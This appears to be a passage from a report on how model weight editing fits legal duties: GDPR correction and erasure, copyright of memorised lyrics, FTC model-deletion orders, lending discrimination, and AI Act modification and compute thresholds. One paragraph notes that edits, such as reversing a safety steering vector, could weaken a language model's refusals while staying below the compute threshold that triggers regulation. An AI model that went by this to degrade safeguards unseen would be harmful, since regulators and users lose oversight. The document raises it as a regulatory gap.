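Methods like ROME replace one fact with another, so they fit a different GDPR right, the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The ICO notes that an organisation's legitimate interests can sometimes override a request for erasure but not a request for correction backed by the necessary evidence. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error, only block information about the person. A factual edit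 could in principle have changed the date, but the model might still have given the wrong age when asked indirectly.

### Using less personal data

Regulators apply the GDPR's data minimisation principle mostly to collecting and storing data. For example, the measures in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) include setting precise collection criteria, excluding certain websites, and filtering or pseudonymising the data afterwards. None of these involves changing a trained model.

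An edit that makes the bank's network ignore postcodes therefore does little to satisfy the principle, and it may even create an obligation to stop collecting them. If the network predicts defaults just as well without postcodes, the bank has good evidence that it never needed them for this purpose and will struggle to justify asking for them on the form.

### Copyrighted works in the weights

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled on song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. GEMA, a German collecting society for music rights, had shown that ChatGPT repeated large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated the lyrics as reproductions under copyright law, both as memorised in the model and as repeated in its answers. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered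 copying to prepare the training material, but not the training itself.

Hogan Lovells adds that storing the lyrics as probability values rather than as plain text made no difference. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. A filter can't satisfy the order against storage because it leaves the lyrics in the weights, but an edit that actually removes them might.

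It is unclear how thorough such an edit would have to be. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that token probabilities for the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%. Suppose a song has 200 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it reproduces the whole song 82% of the time. An edit that lowers each probability to 90% reduces this to less than once in a billion attempts. But many systems can be set to always choose the most probable token, and the edited model would then still reproduce the whole song.

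A convincing edit would need to make other tokens more probable than the correct ones, even when someone rewords the request. GROM removed nearly all word-for-word copying of the Harry Potter novels but left enough copying of news articles that a rights holder would probably object.

Editing also doesn't undo past copying. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the Munich court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim about altered lyrics attributed to the wrong authors. The judgment was not final when Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* appeared, and OpenAI had announced an appeal.

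Unlike the Munich court a week later, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store or reproduce the photographs. On that reasoning, the weights wouldn't need editing. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required the company to destroy its pirated book files but did not require it to change its models. No court or settlement seems to have accepted an edit as a way of removing a work.

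### Orders to delete the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times required companies to destroy models as well as data.

| Company | Alleged conduct | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | Misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | The photos, and models built with users' photos |
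| WW and Kurbo, a weight-loss app (2022) | Collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models built with them |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and models built with them |

Editing a model would be a much less drastic remedy than deleting it, but it wouldn't have satisfied the Everalbum and WW orders. They cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so they would still cover a model after an edit had perfectly removed the data's influence. Part of the orders' purpose is to stop a company from profiting from data it shouldn't have had, and an edit that preserves the model's performance would preserve most of that profit.

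European authorities have more room to accept an edit. They too can order a company to erase a model, but the EDPB says the order must be proportionate and that authorities may consider remedies such as retraining. It also says that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect whether using the model is lawful. An edit that made the model truly anonymous could therefore let the company keep it, although the company could still face a fine. The EDPB describes unlearning techniques as voluntary safeguards that can support a company's case for processing data, but does not say that they fulfil an erasure request.

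### Discrimination

Neither EU nor US law sets a limit on the equalised odds difference, so reducing it from 0.20 to 0.05 does not guarantee that the bank's network is lawful. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice is indirect racial discrimination if it puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The size of the gap is relevant to whether a group is disadvantaged, but has little bearing on whether the practice is justified.

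A network can have equal error rates across groups and still fail another test. In the earlier example with perfect equalised odds, the bank approved 68% of group A and 50% of group B. US regulators use a rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule, that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The rule doesn't govern lending, but the bank would fall short of it, because group B's approval rate is 74% of group A's.

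Edits that take little compute could matter more as evidence. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful even if it serves a business need, when a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. A bank that has computed a Pareto front of edits has a list of possible alternatives. If one of them closes most of the gap between groups and hardly changes the bank's other decisions, the bank will struggle to defend the unedited network. The federal government has moved away from this doctrine, and in an April 2025 executive order the president told agencies to give it low priority. States can still apply their own laws, as Massachusetts did with Earnest three months later.

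Setting a separate cut-off for each group openly treats applicants with the same score differently, which US law prohibits for race in employment tests. An edited network looks safer because it applies the same weights to everyone and doesn't need to know anyone's group when it makes a decision, but using group membership to compute the edit can be close to using the group itself. If group membership isn't an input, the edit can shift one group's results relative to another's only through features that differ between them, such as postcode. For example, it might raise scores in certain postcodes because members of group B live there.

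The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers a rough guide. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates scored well enough. The court ruled this unlawful but said an employer may consider how to make a test fair before anyone takes it. By analogy, an edit made before new applications arrive is easier to defend than one used to reverse decisions the bank has already made. But *Ricci* was about employment, and a court might treat lending differently.

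The bank may also lack the right to use the data it needs. The GDPR treats race and ethnic origin, but not sex or age, as special categories of data, which organisations generally may not process without a specific exception. Jameson observes in *Mind the gap* that none of these exceptions fits model development neatly. The EDPB suggests some leniency for sensitive data that a company collects by accident while scraping the web, but a bank that gathers ethnicity records to correct its network collects them deliberately.

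Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offers a better option. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't work. They have to delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This makes it harder to check later whether the gap has reopened, so the bank might have to collect the data again.

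### Changing a system after its assessment

The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the bank's network would normally count as high-risk. The duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate begin on 2 August 2028. Before putting a high-risk system into service, the provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

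Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. The amount of computation and the number of weights changed are irrelevant. An unplanned edit to a few hundred weights could qualify if it lowered accuracy for some applicants. It is less clear whether an edit that only improves the network would qualify, because "affects" could include a change for the better.

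The bank can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in its first assessment that it will edit the last layer whenever the error gap exceeds 0.05, and by specifying the method, the retain set and the tests an edited network must pass. Providers of credit-scoring systems also carry out their own assessments and don't need an outside body, so a new assessment would be less of a burden.

If the bank bought its network from a vendor and substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of the modified system, with all the duties of a provider. This gives the bank a reason to ask the vendor to make the edit. A system already in use when the duties begin is normally exempt until its design changes significantly, so an edit could in principle bring an old network under the Act. It would be unfortunate if this discouraged banks from correcting unfair networks, but an edit that keeps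 the same inputs, architecture and purpose doesn't seem like a significant change of design.

The United States has a more developed system of advance approval for medical devices. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

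A plan for a skin-cancer classifier could permit edits to its last layer that improve detection on darker skin, as long as detection for any other group falls by no more than one percentage point. The manufacturer would have to discard any edit that failed this test. The guidance deals mainly with retraining, but an edit that the FDA can recompute exactly should be easier to specify in advance than a training run.

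### Small edits and computing thresholds

Different rules apply to general-purpose models such as large language models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. An edit uses far less than this threshold, which the Commission calls indicative.

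Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per weight per token. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. GROM's edit to remove hazardous biology knowledge from this model took about 12 seconds. On a graphics card doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or one twenty-millionth of the threshold.

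Computation is a reasonable but rough indicator of how much ordinary fine-tuning has changed a model, but it doesn't work for edits. Suresh and Hariharan's 5,000 factual edits left Llama 3 much worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and reversing the sign of a steering-vector edit that makes a model safer would probably make the model less safe. Someone could therefore use edits to change a model's risks considerably without becoming a provider under the computing criterion.

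The same problem affects the Act's presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. An edit adds almost nothing to the total, so it won't move a model across the threshold in either direction, even if it removes the dangerous abilities that the threshold is meant to indicate. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

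It would make more sense to require tests of dangerous capabilities and refusals after any modification to a widely used model, regardless of how much computing the modification took, than to lower the computing threshold far enough to cover edits. Lowering it that far would be a mistake, because the law would then also apply to every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a home computer.

### Has anyone edited a deployed model to comply?

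There seems to be no public record of a company editing the weights of a deployed model to meet a legal requirement. The nearest cases used other means. Earnest had to stop using an input, Amsterdam retrained its welfare model, the FTC's orders required deletion, and OpenAI offered to block information about the man whose date of birth its model got wrong.

Recent commitments to regulators don't settle whether an edited model satisfies the law. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had changed or promised to change their data protection practices. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. A stronger way to exercise the right to erasure could involve editing a model, but it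 could equally be a better form for asking a company to filter the model's output.

A company could also have edited a model without announcing it. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell the person who made a request what it did in response, and usually to tell anyone it shared the data with, but not to tell the public. The first evidence of an edit made to comply with the law may therefore be a letter to someone like the bank's borrower.
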